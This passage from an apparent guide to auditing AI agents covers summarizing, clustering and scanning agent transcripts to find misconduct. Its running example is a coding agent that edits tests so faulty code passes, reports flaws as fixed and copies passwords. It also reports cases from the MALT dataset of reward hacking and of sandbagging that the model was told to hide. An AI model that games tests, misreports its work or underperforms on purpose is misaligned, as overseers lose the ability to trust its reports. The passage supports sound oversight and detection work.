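Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a summary is made for the wrong kind of reader, starting with simulated readers. One setting was an HIV treatment simulator, in which the agent turns two drugs on or off based on six measurements. Another was a grid of colored tiles, each color with its own reward. With the summaries that the researchers later showed to people, simulated readers in the HIV setting predicted 89 to 91 percent of unseen actions when the examples suited them, but 44 to 76 percent when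 the examples were meant for the other kind of reader. In the grid, they predicted 63 to 91 percent with examples that suited them and 20 to 24 percent with examples meant for the other kind, while guessing would have scored 20 percent.

Then 147 people each saw one summary and predicted nine actions. In the HIV setting, 78 percent described matching cases, and only one person described reasoning about goals. People who saw the examples chosen for case-matchers got 45 percent of predictions right, compared with 33 percent for those who saw the examples chosen for goal-inferrers. In the grid, the type of summary made little difference (38 and 37 percent), and people varied more in their approach. The 20 who described inferring goals were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the 11 who described matching cases. These groups were small and people chose their own approach,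 so those who inferred goals may just have been more careful.

People did far worse than the simulated readers, partly because they looked at the wrong features. Some thought the agent in the grid was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile color mattered. Similarly, a customer could decide that the coding agent tampers with tests in old code, when the tampering actually depends on the length of the repair. A caption naming the relevant feature might prevent this mistake more easily than another example would.

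Lage and colleagues suspect that people match cases when a subject is unfamiliar. If so, a customer's engineers and its lawyers may need different examples from the same audit. But in simulations for *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), the same team found that some summaries of the HIV and Pac-Man agents worked reasonably well for both kinds of reader, although none did in the grid.

The reader's existing beliefs also matter. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, selected examples that contradicted the reader's expectations. People then did better on difficult test questions but worse on easy ones. An auditor with room for only a few examples may therefore have to choose between preparing customers for unusual cases and making sure they understand the ordinary ones.

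### Finding where two agents diverge

A customer choosing between the current agent and its replacement needs a different kind of example, like the clips that helped people pick the better Frogger player. DISAGREEMENTS, the method Amitai and Amir used to find those clips, follows one agent, called the Leader, through a game. At each state, the program checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. If the choices differ, the program lets the Disagreer take over for a few steps (five in Frogger) and records where it ends up. The program then returns to the point of disagreement and follows the Leader again. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations arise.

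Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore scores each disagreement by the states the agents reach, *s*ᴸ and *s*ᴰ:

$$\text{importance} = \big|V(s^L) - V(s^D)\big|, \qquad V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)$$

Here *V*_L(*s*) and *V*_D(*s*) are the two agents' highest Q-values in state *s*, each rescaled from 0 to 1 so they can be compared. The program then selects the highest-scoring disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state.

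Suppose the current coding agent edits a failing test, while its replacement repairs the code. A few steps later, the current agent assigns a value of 0.5 to its own position and 0.8 to the replacement's. The replacement assigns 0.3 and 0.9 to the same two positions. Adding both agents' values gives 0.8 for the current agent's position and 1.7 for the replacement's, so the disagreement scores 0.9, the difference between the totals. If the agents had only opened two files in a different order, the totals might be 1.50 and 1.52, for a score of 0.02.

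Adding the two agents' values together can hide a conflict of goals. If each agent values its own position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2, both totals are 1.1 and the score is zero. The highest scores go to disagreements where both agents prefer the same outcome. That suits a game like Frogger, where one agent is plainly better, but an auditor may care most about cases where the agents pursue different goals. The method also misses flaws that the two agents share, since they don't disagree there.

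Amitai and Amir also ran a study with highway-driving agents that had different goals, such as driving fast in the right-hand lane or keeping away from other cars. Forty-five people used both kinds of summary to judge which agent gave more weight to a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for only one of the two pairs of agents, and mostly by accident, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the agent that kept its distance showed it only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS seemed to do worse, though not significantly. An agent trained to keep well behind the car ahead happened to have an empty lane in its clips, so it sped up and looked inconsiderate. A few clips can mislead viewers in this way whichever method selects them.

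For language-model agents, the auditor can resend recorded requests to both versions and compare the replies, which requires no Q-values. The auditor should sample each version perhaps 20 times per request and, because the replies will almost never be identical, sort them into types, such as repairing the code, editing the test or asking the customer. If the current version edits the test in 14 of 20 replies and the replacement in 3, that request belongs in the summary. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) measures how far two agents' behavior diverges to address a similar problem in robots, whose movements don't come from a short list of distinct actions. The auditor should also use requests from the replacement's own test runs, because the archive contains only situations the current version got into.

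### Summaries written by a language model

Clips and passages leave readers to find the pattern. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe it. Their agents mostly moved around small grids, picking up keys and opening doors. A simple program described each observation and action in a sentence, for example that a locked door was ahead and a key was to the left. The language model received 50 of these captioned episodes per agent, along with an explanation of the task, and described the agent's strategy. The text from a longer survival game did not fit into the model's input, so the model summarized it in parts and then summarized those summaries.

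The model wrote several versions of each summary. Another program converted each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists, and measured each version's distance from the average. It kept the version at the median distance, since the closest versions tended to be too general and the farthest too specific.

To check the results, graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the model's summaries covered 84 percent of the students' points, and the students confirmed 84 percent of the model's points, with partial matches counting as half. The students all rejected the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on adjacent tiles. That sounds like sensible behavior for an agent in a maze, and a reader who had not watched the agent would have no reason to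 doubt the claim.

A summary can also mislead by leaving out exceptions. The model wrote that one agent finished its episodes efficiently with near-maximal rewards, but that agent failed in 7 percent of episodes. The omission would be a minor flaw in a description of typical behavior, but an auditor may be looking for exactly those failures. The selection step probably makes the problem worse. If only one of ten versions mentions a copied password, the program is likely to discard that version for being unusually far from the average.

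In a study of 192 people, 75.5 percent preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS video clips, and the written summaries received higher ratings on all eight measures, including clarity and accuracy. But when people had to match a summary to the right agent among three videos, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. The earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (2025) by Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39 for the three questions, which do not consistently favor either format. On the third question, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

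The comments suggest where the extra confidence came from. One reader was pleased that the text explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. Another believed it had revealed the agent's code, including a rule to turn right at walls. But the language model that wrote the text was given only the agent's rewards and captions of what it observed and did, so any reason in the text was an inference. That rule may well describe the agent's movements, but the agent could have learned something quite different that produces the same turns in these mazes.

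An auditor can reduce the risk by turning each general claim into one that can be checked by counting episodes. "The agent usually repairs the code" could become "the agent edits a test in fewer than 10 percent of episodes with three or more failed attempts," with links to episodes where it did and did not edit a test. The auditor can then check the claim against the random sample. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly convert written explanations into explicit rules so that they can evaluate them. They note that ensuring the explanations are correct remains a challenge.

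### Adding the agent's reasons

Better evidence about an agent's priorities can come from the agent itself, if its developer trained it to keep different kinds of reward separate. This is called reward decomposition, and it splits each Q-value into parts:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

At the Ms. Pac-Man junction, for example, the value of 750 for going right is made up of 50 for the power pellet, 300 for ghosts and 400 for small pellets. A bar chart of these parts shows what attracts the agent to the move, which a clip of the agent turning right does not.

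In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested such charts with 127 people in a highway simulator and 159 in Pac-Man. People had to work out what each agent prioritized. Some saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw random moments, and half of each group saw still images with bar charts instead of video. The charts significantly improved people's answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only without the charts. Charts with HIGHLIGHTS moments were no better overall than charts with random moments, though they may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together.

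Saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice, have been less useful. Huber and colleagues added them to HIGHLIGHTS videos in 2021, and Septon and colleagues report that the maps did little to improve people's understanding. A map can show that a ghost influenced the agent's choice, but not whether the agent planned to flee the ghost or eat it. The maps were also hard to follow in moving video, so the later study used still images.

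The questions in the reward decomposition experiments were about exactly the priorities that the charts display. Reward decomposition also has to be part of the agent's training, so an auditor usually can't add it to a finished language-model agent. But if the developer trained the coding agent with separate rewards for passing tests and for following instructions, the auditor should ask for them. The agent's written reasoning is not a substitute, because it is text the agent produced rather than a breakdown of its values.

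### Testing a summary before anyone relies on it

Auditors can use the method of these experiments to test their own summaries. Before selecting examples, the auditor can set aside 30 episodes from the random sample and cut each off just before an important decision. Colleagues who have not seen those episodes then read the summary and predict what the agent did next. A second group should make the same predictions after spending equal time on randomly chosen passages. If the second group does as well, selecting the examples carefully did not improve the predictions.

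The mix of test cases matters because an unbalanced one can give a high score to someone who has learned nothing. If the agent tampers with tests in 4 percent of episodes, someone who always predicts an honest repair will be right 96 percent of the time. Lage and colleagues avoided this by making each action equally common among their test questions, and Huang and colleagues included one question for each strategy. To balance the test, the auditor may need to add cases of tampering from elsewhere, and the score then applies to the balanced test, not to the archive. Some questions should be hard, since easy ones may favor a different summary than hard ones do.

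Small tests can reveal only large differences. If a reader gets 21 of 30 predictions right, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true accuracy is roughly 51 to 85 percent. Reliably detecting a gap like the 45 versus 33 percent in the HIV study takes about 260 independent answers for each summary, and answers from the same person are not fully independent. A firm that does many audits could pool results across them to learn which kinds of summary work.

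When a summary is meant to help someone choose between two versions of an agent, the test should involve that choice. The auditor can hide the versions' names, show readers pairs of unseen episodes, and ask which version produced which. The versions need to be similar enough for the test to be hard. One of the three agents in Admoni and colleagues' matching task acted at random, and a summary that helps people recognize such an agent may not help them distinguish two competent ones. Readers should also say which version they would choose for a particular job, because they might recognize each version's style and still misjudge which is safer.

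Readers should also state how sure they are of each prediction, because confidence was as poor a guide to accuracy in these studies as in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments. The people who saw the disagreements in Frogger made better choices than the others but were no more confident or satisfied. Septon and colleagues also found that reward charts improved people's answers without making them more confident than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

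Huang and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence by counting a person's confidence, from 1 to 7, as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. This penalizes confident mistakes, but someone who knew the rule and thought they had a 60 percent chance of being right would do best by claiming a 7. The Brier score avoids this problem. Readers state the probability that they are right, and the auditor averages the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If two readers each get 60 percent of their answers right, but one always claims to be 90 percent sure and the other 60 percent, the overconfident reader, who would be more dangerous in charge of the agent's permissions, scores 0.33 and the other scores 0.24.

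Readers' mistakes show which examples are missing. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes a system that alternates examples with tests, gives feedback, and offers further examples on whatever the person got wrong. It reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43 percent compared with a baseline. An auditor can do this with a few colleagues, but each round needs new test episodes, because readers who have received feedback on an episode already know how it ends. All these episodes come from situations the agent has already faced, so to learn whether the summary helps customers predict what the agent would do with a live database, the auditor has to collect their predictions and then run the agent on a realistic copy.

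## Grouping episodes into kinds of behavior

An auditor who reads 300 of 100,000 transcripts leaves 99,700 unread, however they choose the 300, and some of the unread ones may contain behavior that nobody has thought to look for. Clustering gives a rough overview of the whole archive. A program sorts the episodes into groups of similar ones, and the auditor reads a few from each group.

Much of the work on agents follows *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without staff reading their conversations. A language model describes each conversation in a sentence or two. A second program turns each description into a list of numbers, and a third groups similar lists. A language model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, which an analyst can explore.

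### What the description should record

The later steps work only from the descriptions, so the groups depend heavily on what the first model was asked to write down. Here is one episode of the coding agent, described in four ways.

| Question | Description | Likely neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| What was the topic? | Repairing a login flaw triggered by an empty password | Other login repairs, honest or not |
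| What actions did the agent take? | Read six files, ran the tests three times, edited one test file | Jobs with similar tool use, including legitimate test updates |
| What was the outcome? | The tests pass, but an empty password still opens the account | Other repairs that only appeared to work |
| How did the agent conduct itself? | After three failures, changed the test and reported the flaw as fixed | Test tampering in any kind of job |

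Clio's standard question is what the user asked for, so it groups episodes by topic. This would spread the 4,000 episodes of test tampering across every kind of job. A question about how the agent behaved would group most of them together.

Grouping steps by topic can still reveal things that grouping them by conduct doesn't. In *Taxi*, a report on a security company's tool for analyzing agents, Dar (2026) grouped the same steps both ways, using 10,515 runs in which four models judged whether security warnings about code were real. The first grouping was by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. The second was by what the code was about, and it showed that all four models were right only about a quarter of the time on certain subjects, including warnings about web-page code.

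It makes sense to ask several questions in one pass, since reading the transcript takes the most resources. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) has a model record six things about each run: its result, the root error, the use of specialist models, how the agent verified its work, how it planned, and how well it carried out the plan. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a tool that labels every turn and ties each label to a quotation, so readers can check the label.

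The wording of the prompt also affects the descriptions. Clio's prompt instructs the describing model to assume neither good nor bad faith, which suits an audit. It also instructs the model to leave out proper nouns, which could remove the name of the server an agent sent a password to.

Long episodes are hard to describe in two sentences. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's descriptions by hand, the main fault they found was that descriptions of long conversations on several topics left out some of the requests. A description of a 400-message coding transcript could have the same fault. Dar avoids it by grouping individual steps, but for the 100,000 episodes that would mean grouping 40 million items. Taxi handles that many items by converting the text of each step directly into numbers, without having a language model read it first. A compromise would be to split each transcript into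 ten passages of 40 messages and describe each passage, which would produce a million descriptions.

### From descriptions to named groups

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A model is trained to produce similar embeddings for texts with similar meanings. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so every description becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space.

Clio groups the points with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the program places *k* centers among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. This looks for the grouping that minimizes

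$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of episode *i* and μ is the center of its group. The program may settle on a grouping that is good without being the best, and which one it finds depends on where the centers started.

Tamkin and colleagues tried other algorithms but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, given that kinds of conversation have no sharp boundaries. However, k-means puts every episode in a group, no matter how odd the episode is. HDBSCAN instead groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses HDBSCAN to group agents' steps and collects the unassigned steps in a separate outlier group, which an auditor would want to read early.

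To name a group, Clio gives a language model 50 random descriptions from inside it and the 50 nearest ones from outside, which helps the model find a name that sets the group apart. To build the hierarchy, the program gathers similar groups into neighborhoods of about 40, and the model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood. It then merges duplicates, assigns every group to a category and renames the categories to fit the groups assigned to them. The program repeats this until the top level has few enough categories to browse.

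Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, sorted into 1,000 groups, costs $48.81. If the coding transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, describing them at the same prices would cost about $2,500. METR's much more thorough method would cost about $30 million.

The auditor then reads examples from each group. Dar recommends those closest to the group's center, those farthest from it, and a varied selection. If the farthest ones seem to show a different activity, the group needs splitting. If the examples from two groups are similar, the groups probably belong together. Dar also advises deciding which episodes belong in each group before naming the groups, then reading all the names side by side.

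### Clio's privacy rules and test results

Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The model that writes the descriptions leaves out private details, and so does the model that names the groups. The program discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the descriptions and none of the group summaries. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the minimum group size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example.

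Anthropic drops the size rule and the final check when it searches for abuse. In one such search, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so someone reading them one at a time would probably have passed them all. But the accounts turned out to be coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

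Clio's test results are good for its intended purpose. Reviewers judged 96 percent of 200 descriptions accurate, and found that about 3 percent of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there. Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio sorted these into small groups, then assigned them to the right topic 94 percent of the time. The figure was 84 percent on a similar set of harmful topics. The researchers believe it was lower partly because the model wrote and described such material evasively.

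These figures are weak evidence of how well the program would work in an audit for rare misconduct. The artificial conversations differed by topic, and the topics were all common. The program also received the list of 20 topics in advance for the final assignment. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### Applying the procedure to agents

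Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's privacy-preserving tools to study agents' actions. Claude scored 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores. One of the riskiest groups, with an average risk score of 6.0, consisted of calls that built hidden ways to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many such calls came from tests.

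The researchers could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same run, so the groups show kinds of action, not kinds of episode. Runs with many calls were also overrepresented, just as frequent posters were in METR's sample of messages. Anthropic avoided the first problem in a later study of its own coding product by analyzing about 400,000 whole sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, classified topic and conduct separately. They collected 252,557 sessions from a coding agent and a general-purpose assistant, and reserved 10,000 from each for discovery. They sorted these by domain and type of task. To classify conduct, one model extracted possible misconduct with supporting evidence, and a stronger model grouped equivalent findings. After manual selection and review, they kept 28 kinds of misconduct for their main evaluation, including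 claims that tests had passed when the agent had never run them.

The research lab Transluce built Docent, a tool for searching and grouping agent transcripts. One of its first uses was on InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators use to assess cyber risk. Docent showed that the agent kept calling software packages that were not installed in the test environment. Once Transluce added them, the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved rose from 68.6 to 78 percent, so the first figure had understated the model's ability.

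Transluce's *Search and clustering* describes how to look for such faults. The user selects the failed runs, has a model search each one for problems with the environment, and groups the results. The page now recommends a newer method, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*. A coding agent writes a program in which a model first answers a question about each transcript. One more model call then sorts all the answers into groups, and later calls divide each group further. Transluce suggests repeating this until each kind of failure is specific enough for a developer to act on.

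The single call limits how far this method scales. At 100 tokens each, answers about 100,000 episodes would come to 10 million tokens, so the auditor would have to split them across several calls. Each step can also cite only what it was given, so a conclusion drawn from summaries cites the summaries, and the auditor has to trace it back to the transcripts.

Dar reports cases like the InterCode one from Taxi's use in practice. In one group of steps, agents repeatedly tried a tool that wasn't installed and then gave up. In another, agents investigated things outside the one target the user had allowed. The second set of runs had succeeded by the usual measure, so a list of failures would not have included them. These are the developer's own anecdotes, but they show why successful episodes are worth grouping as well as failed ones.

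### Grouping runs by numbers instead of words

In reinforcement learning, researchers can often skip the written description because the simulator already records states and actions as numbers. Huang and colleagues clustered their driving agent's critical states this way.

Auditors can group whole runs in a similar way, by measuring how agents behave. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) did this for 154 agents in 43 experiments where agents competed for a shared resource. The researchers computed six measures for each agent, including how often it asked for the resource, how often it succeeded, and how long it went without. They then used k-means to sort the agents into three groups, which they labeled opportunistic (48 percent of agents), aggressive (27 percent) and conservative (25 percent).

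The groups had a silhouette score of 0.458. For each point, this score compares *a*, the average distance to its own group, with *b*, the average distance to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap. A second algorithm produced a similar three-way split. But the experiments lasted from 30 to 100 rounds, and an agent in a 30-round experiment can't go without the resource for 60 rounds. So the groups may partly reflect the length of the experiment, and a second algorithm working on the same six numbers would have the same problem.

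*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to look for patterns in batches of summarized trajectories, then propose 10 to 20 hypotheses about how behavior changes during training. Such hypotheses could help an auditor with access to training records work out when a habit such as test tampering began.

### How a group hides 50 episodes

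Suppose the auditor sorts the 100,000 episodes into 50 groups, which gives an average of 2,000 each. All 50 episodes with a copied password land in one such group, among ordinary login repairs. The auditor reads five of its members at random. The chance of meeting a copied password is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{2000}\right)^5 \approx 0.12$$

so the auditor will miss the behavior 88 percent of the time. It would take about 115 readings from this one group to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

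K-means has little reason to separate the 50. Splitting a group into parts of *n*₁ and *n*₂ episodes, with centers a distance *D* apart, reduces the total that the algorithm minimizes by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2$$

Separating the 50 from the other 1,950 therefore gains about 49*D*². Halving another group of 2,000 gains more, about 56*D*², when the centers of the two halves are only a third as far apart. An extra group will tend to split thousands of routine repairs over a minor difference before it separates 50 episodes that differ in a major way.

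The group's name won't help either. A sample of 50 of the 2,000 descriptions would include one or two password copies on average, and under Clio's instructions the name should reflect most of the descriptions. Reading the most central examples is worse than reading at random. If the descriptions mention the password, those episodes probably lie toward the edge of the group, and the five closest to the center may include none of them.

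A minimum group size can remove the behavior even when the clustering has worked. If 45 of the 50 episodes formed a group, a threshold of 50 would delete it. A minimum number of separate accounts would also delete it if all the episodes came from one customer. Auditors who receive only the finished groups should therefore ask the company what it discarded. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which 98 outputs of an access-control agent fall into groups of 58 and 37 and three groups of one. It treats those three as negligible, but an auditor should read them first.

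A group's average score can also hide a small number of high-risk episodes. If the 50 episodes scored 9 for risk and the other 1,950 scored 1, the group's average would be 1.2. The auditor should therefore rank groups by their highest scores as well as their averages.

Looking for patterns in batches can also miss rare behavior. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary software, shuffles summaries of runs into random batches and has a model find recurring behavior in each. With 1,000 batches of 100 episodes, only about one batch would contain two episodes in which the agent copied a password. In nearly all the others, the behavior would appear at most once, so the model would not see it recur.

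### Looking for what the large groups hide

One remedy is finer clustering. Suppose the auditor splits the group of 2,000 into 20 subgroups of 100, and all the password copies fall into one subgroup and make up half of it. An auditor who reads five random episodes from that subgroup would find at least one copy 97 percent of the time. But reading five episodes from every subgroup means reading 100 in total, and an auditor who read 100 random episodes from the undivided group would have found a copy about 92 percent of the time.

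The larger benefit is that the subgroup's name will probably mention the password copies, since they make up about 25 of the 50 descriptions a model uses to name it. At that level of detail the whole archive has 1,000 groups, and the auditor can read their short names in about an hour. This works only if the copies end up in the same group, which is more likely when the descriptions concern the agent's conduct.

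The auditor can also search for outliers by ranking the episodes in each group by their distance from its center and reading the farthest ones. Dar instead looked for unusual sequences by sorting every step into a kind of behavior, estimating how often each kind followed another, and picking out the least likely runs. Outliers are worth reading, but they usually have an innocent explanation. In most of the runs Dar picked out, the agent had gone to unusual places, such as test files and templates, and correctly concluded that the code there was not in production use.

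A related search for rare steps leading to a final verdict was more useful. It found that three of the four models were less likely to call the code vulnerable right after a failed search or file read. Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts didn't change, even when its own malformed request had caused the failure.

None of these searches can recover what the descriptions left out. If the model omitted the copied password from 20 of the 50 descriptions, those 20 episodes will look like ordinary login repairs at every level of detail. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by comparing descriptions with full transcripts for the episodes in the random sample.

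### Checking whether the groups are stable

A clustering program returns groups even if the archive contains no natural ones, so the auditor should rerun the procedure, changing one thing at a time. A new random seed changes the starting positions of the centers and adds almost no computation, because the embeddings can be reused. Rewording the description prompt shows whether the groups depend on phrasing. The new prompt should cover the same subject, since descriptions of topic ought to produce different groups from descriptions of conduct. Using another developer's model to write the descriptions shows whether the groups depend on one model's tendencies, such as the leniency that METR noticed in GPT-5.6 Sol.

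To compare two groupings, the auditor can take every pair of episodes and ask whether the two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. Some agreement will occur by chance, and the adjusted Rand index corrects for it:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{\text{maximum agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 when two runs group the episodes identically and averages 0 when the groupings are unrelated. Because it counts pairs of episodes, and large groups contain most of the pairs, it can stay high even if the second run splits up a group of 50. A better check for a small group is to find its closest match in the other run and divide the number of episodes the two groups share by the number that appear in either. If a group of 60 shares 48 episodes with a group of 55 in the second run, the overlap is 48/67, or 72 percent.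 If the group's episodes are instead scattered across a dozen groups, the auditor shouldn't report it as a distinct kind of behavior without reading more of them.

Describing all 100,000 episodes again may cost too much. A random sample of 5,000 would be enough to test the large groups but would contain only two or three password copies, so the auditor should add every member of the small groups that look important. An unstable group can still contain real misconduct, and a copied password is a finding even if the program groups it differently the second time.

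### Why the size of a group is not a rate

Suppose a group named "edits a test after repeated failures" has 3,000 members. Reporting that the agent tampers with tests in 3 percent of episodes would be a mistake, because in some members the agent will have corrected a test that was wrong, and other cases of tampering will be in groups with other names.

The group is still useful for estimating the rate, because it can serve as a stratum. Suppose the auditor reads 60 random members and finds tampering in 48, then reads 240 random episodes from the other 97,000 and finds it in 4. The estimated total is

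$$3{,}000\times\frac{48}{60} + 97{,}000\times\frac{4}{240} \approx 4{,}017$$

or 4.0 percent of the archive. The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a simple random sample of 300. About 40 percent of the estimated cases lie outside the group that seemed to contain them.

Auditors should estimate the rate of a kind of behavior from episodes they did not use to define it, because counting the episodes where they first noticed it would inflate the rate. Min and colleagues did not reuse their 20,000 discovery sessions for a similar reason. Estimating how many kinds of behavior remain unseen takes a separate calculation, since the number of groups does not show this.

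*Gym-Anything* separates discovering patterns from counting them. It merged the patterns from its batches into a list of 15, then had a model check the summary of every run for each one. One pattern, abandoning a program's graphical interface for the command line or another tool, appeared in 38 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. Those percentages depend on how accurately the model recognized the pattern and on whether the summaries mentioned it.

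## Having language models read every transcript

Language models can read all 100,000 of the coding agent's transcripts. They usually do so inside a scanner, a program that applies the same question to every transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the documentation for an open-source tool that the company built with the AI Security Institute, describes two main kinds of scanner. A text-pattern scanner searches for specified words, such as "password" or "token", and costs almost nothing to run. A model-based scanner gives a language model the transcript and the question, and returns the model's answer with references to the relevant messages.

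One pass over the archive would cost about $2,500 if it costs about as much as writing Clio's descriptions. Scanners make mistakes, and even a low error rate over 100,000 transcripts can produce more false cases than real ones. An auditor tempted by the low price to report whatever the scanner returns could therefore report mostly false cases.

### Writing the question

The institute and its partners, including METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have published a procedure for building scanners in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The steps are to settle the purpose, organize the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build the scanner, validate it against human labels, and only then use the results.

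The worked example concerns cybersecurity exercises on which a model had scored unexpectedly low. Removing empty and unfinished runs left 1,247 transcripts from four models. (An auditor should be more hesitant to discard such runs, since an agent that crashed a customer's server may have left an unfinished transcript.) In some of the low-scoring runs, the agent had declined key steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases, but the models refused in too many different ways for a word list to catch them all.

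Dubois and colleagues wrote a scanner that uses a language model to sort transcripts into four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal. They tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. Sometimes the model continued the exercise in the transcript instead of grading it, so they reworded the prompt to make clear that the model should assess the transcript.

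The model should be asked whether the coding agent edited, skipped or deleted a test so that faulty code would pass, when the customer had not asked for a change to the tests. "Did it cheat?" is too vague. The instructions should include examples of both cheating and acceptable behavior, such as correcting a test that was itself wrong. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category, which can catch behavior nobody had thought of. They advise asking for an explanation before the verdict. They also advise asking for citations, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

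Auditors need to split long transcripts because models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. But if an auditor cuts 400 messages into ten pieces, the piece with the edited test may not include the customer's request, and without it the scanner can't determine whether the customer wanted the edit. Each piece should therefore begin with that request.

### Measuring the errors on fresh labels

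To find out how often the scanner is wrong, people have to label some of the same transcripts, ideally without seeing its answers. One careful reader is enough for factual questions, such as whether a command failed. Several readers should label questions that require judgment, because their disagreements show where the definition is unclear.

The two most important measures of a scanner are its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean transcripts it flags. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a scanner that never flags anything would be 96 percent accurate on test tampering.

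On 400 labeled samples, the refusal scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused at all, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99 percent of the time. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect scanner. But refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and precision depends on how common real cases are among the transcripts. A scanner with 98 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate has an F1 score of 0.97 if half the transcripts are real cases. The same scanner scores 0.28 in an archive where 1 percent are. An auditor should therefore ask for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately.

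While checking the results, Dubois and colleagues found agents that had given up and declared the exercise unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. The revision is sensible, but the transcripts that prompted it can no longer serve as an independent test. Mohl and colleagues instead developed their scanners on one set of transcripts, some with violations they had planted, then froze the scanners and tested them on another set.

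The auditor could do the same by dividing the random sample of 300 in half. Each half would contain about six cases of test tampering, which is too few. If the scanner caught all six in the second half, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 54 percent. The auditor needs to add cases from the transcripts the scanner flags, and to read a random selection of the ones it doesn't flag, because any cases it misses are among those. The two groups are then combined with weights, as in any stratified sample. If the model inside the scanner changes, the auditor has to measure the error rates again.

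### A collection of known misconduct

Testing a scanner requires labeled examples of misconduct, which are scarce. METR (2025) built a dataset of them called MALT, with 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It concentrates on reward hacking, which is exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the task's makers didn't intend, and sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than one could.

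The examples of reward hacking in MALT are real cases that METR found in existing runs. METR searched for odd scores and for words such as "exploit" and "hack", used some automated classification, and had people review every case. This yielded 103 runs. In one, an agent asked to make a training script run faster skipped the training and presented the original model as the newly trained one.

METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found only 32 cases, in which agents gave up early with plenty of resources left. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without getting caught. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have made detection too easy, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the reasoning from every run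 through the same process so that signs of editing would not reveal the sandbagging, and it found no wrong edits in the hundred runs it checked. MALT contains 1,505 of these prompted runs.

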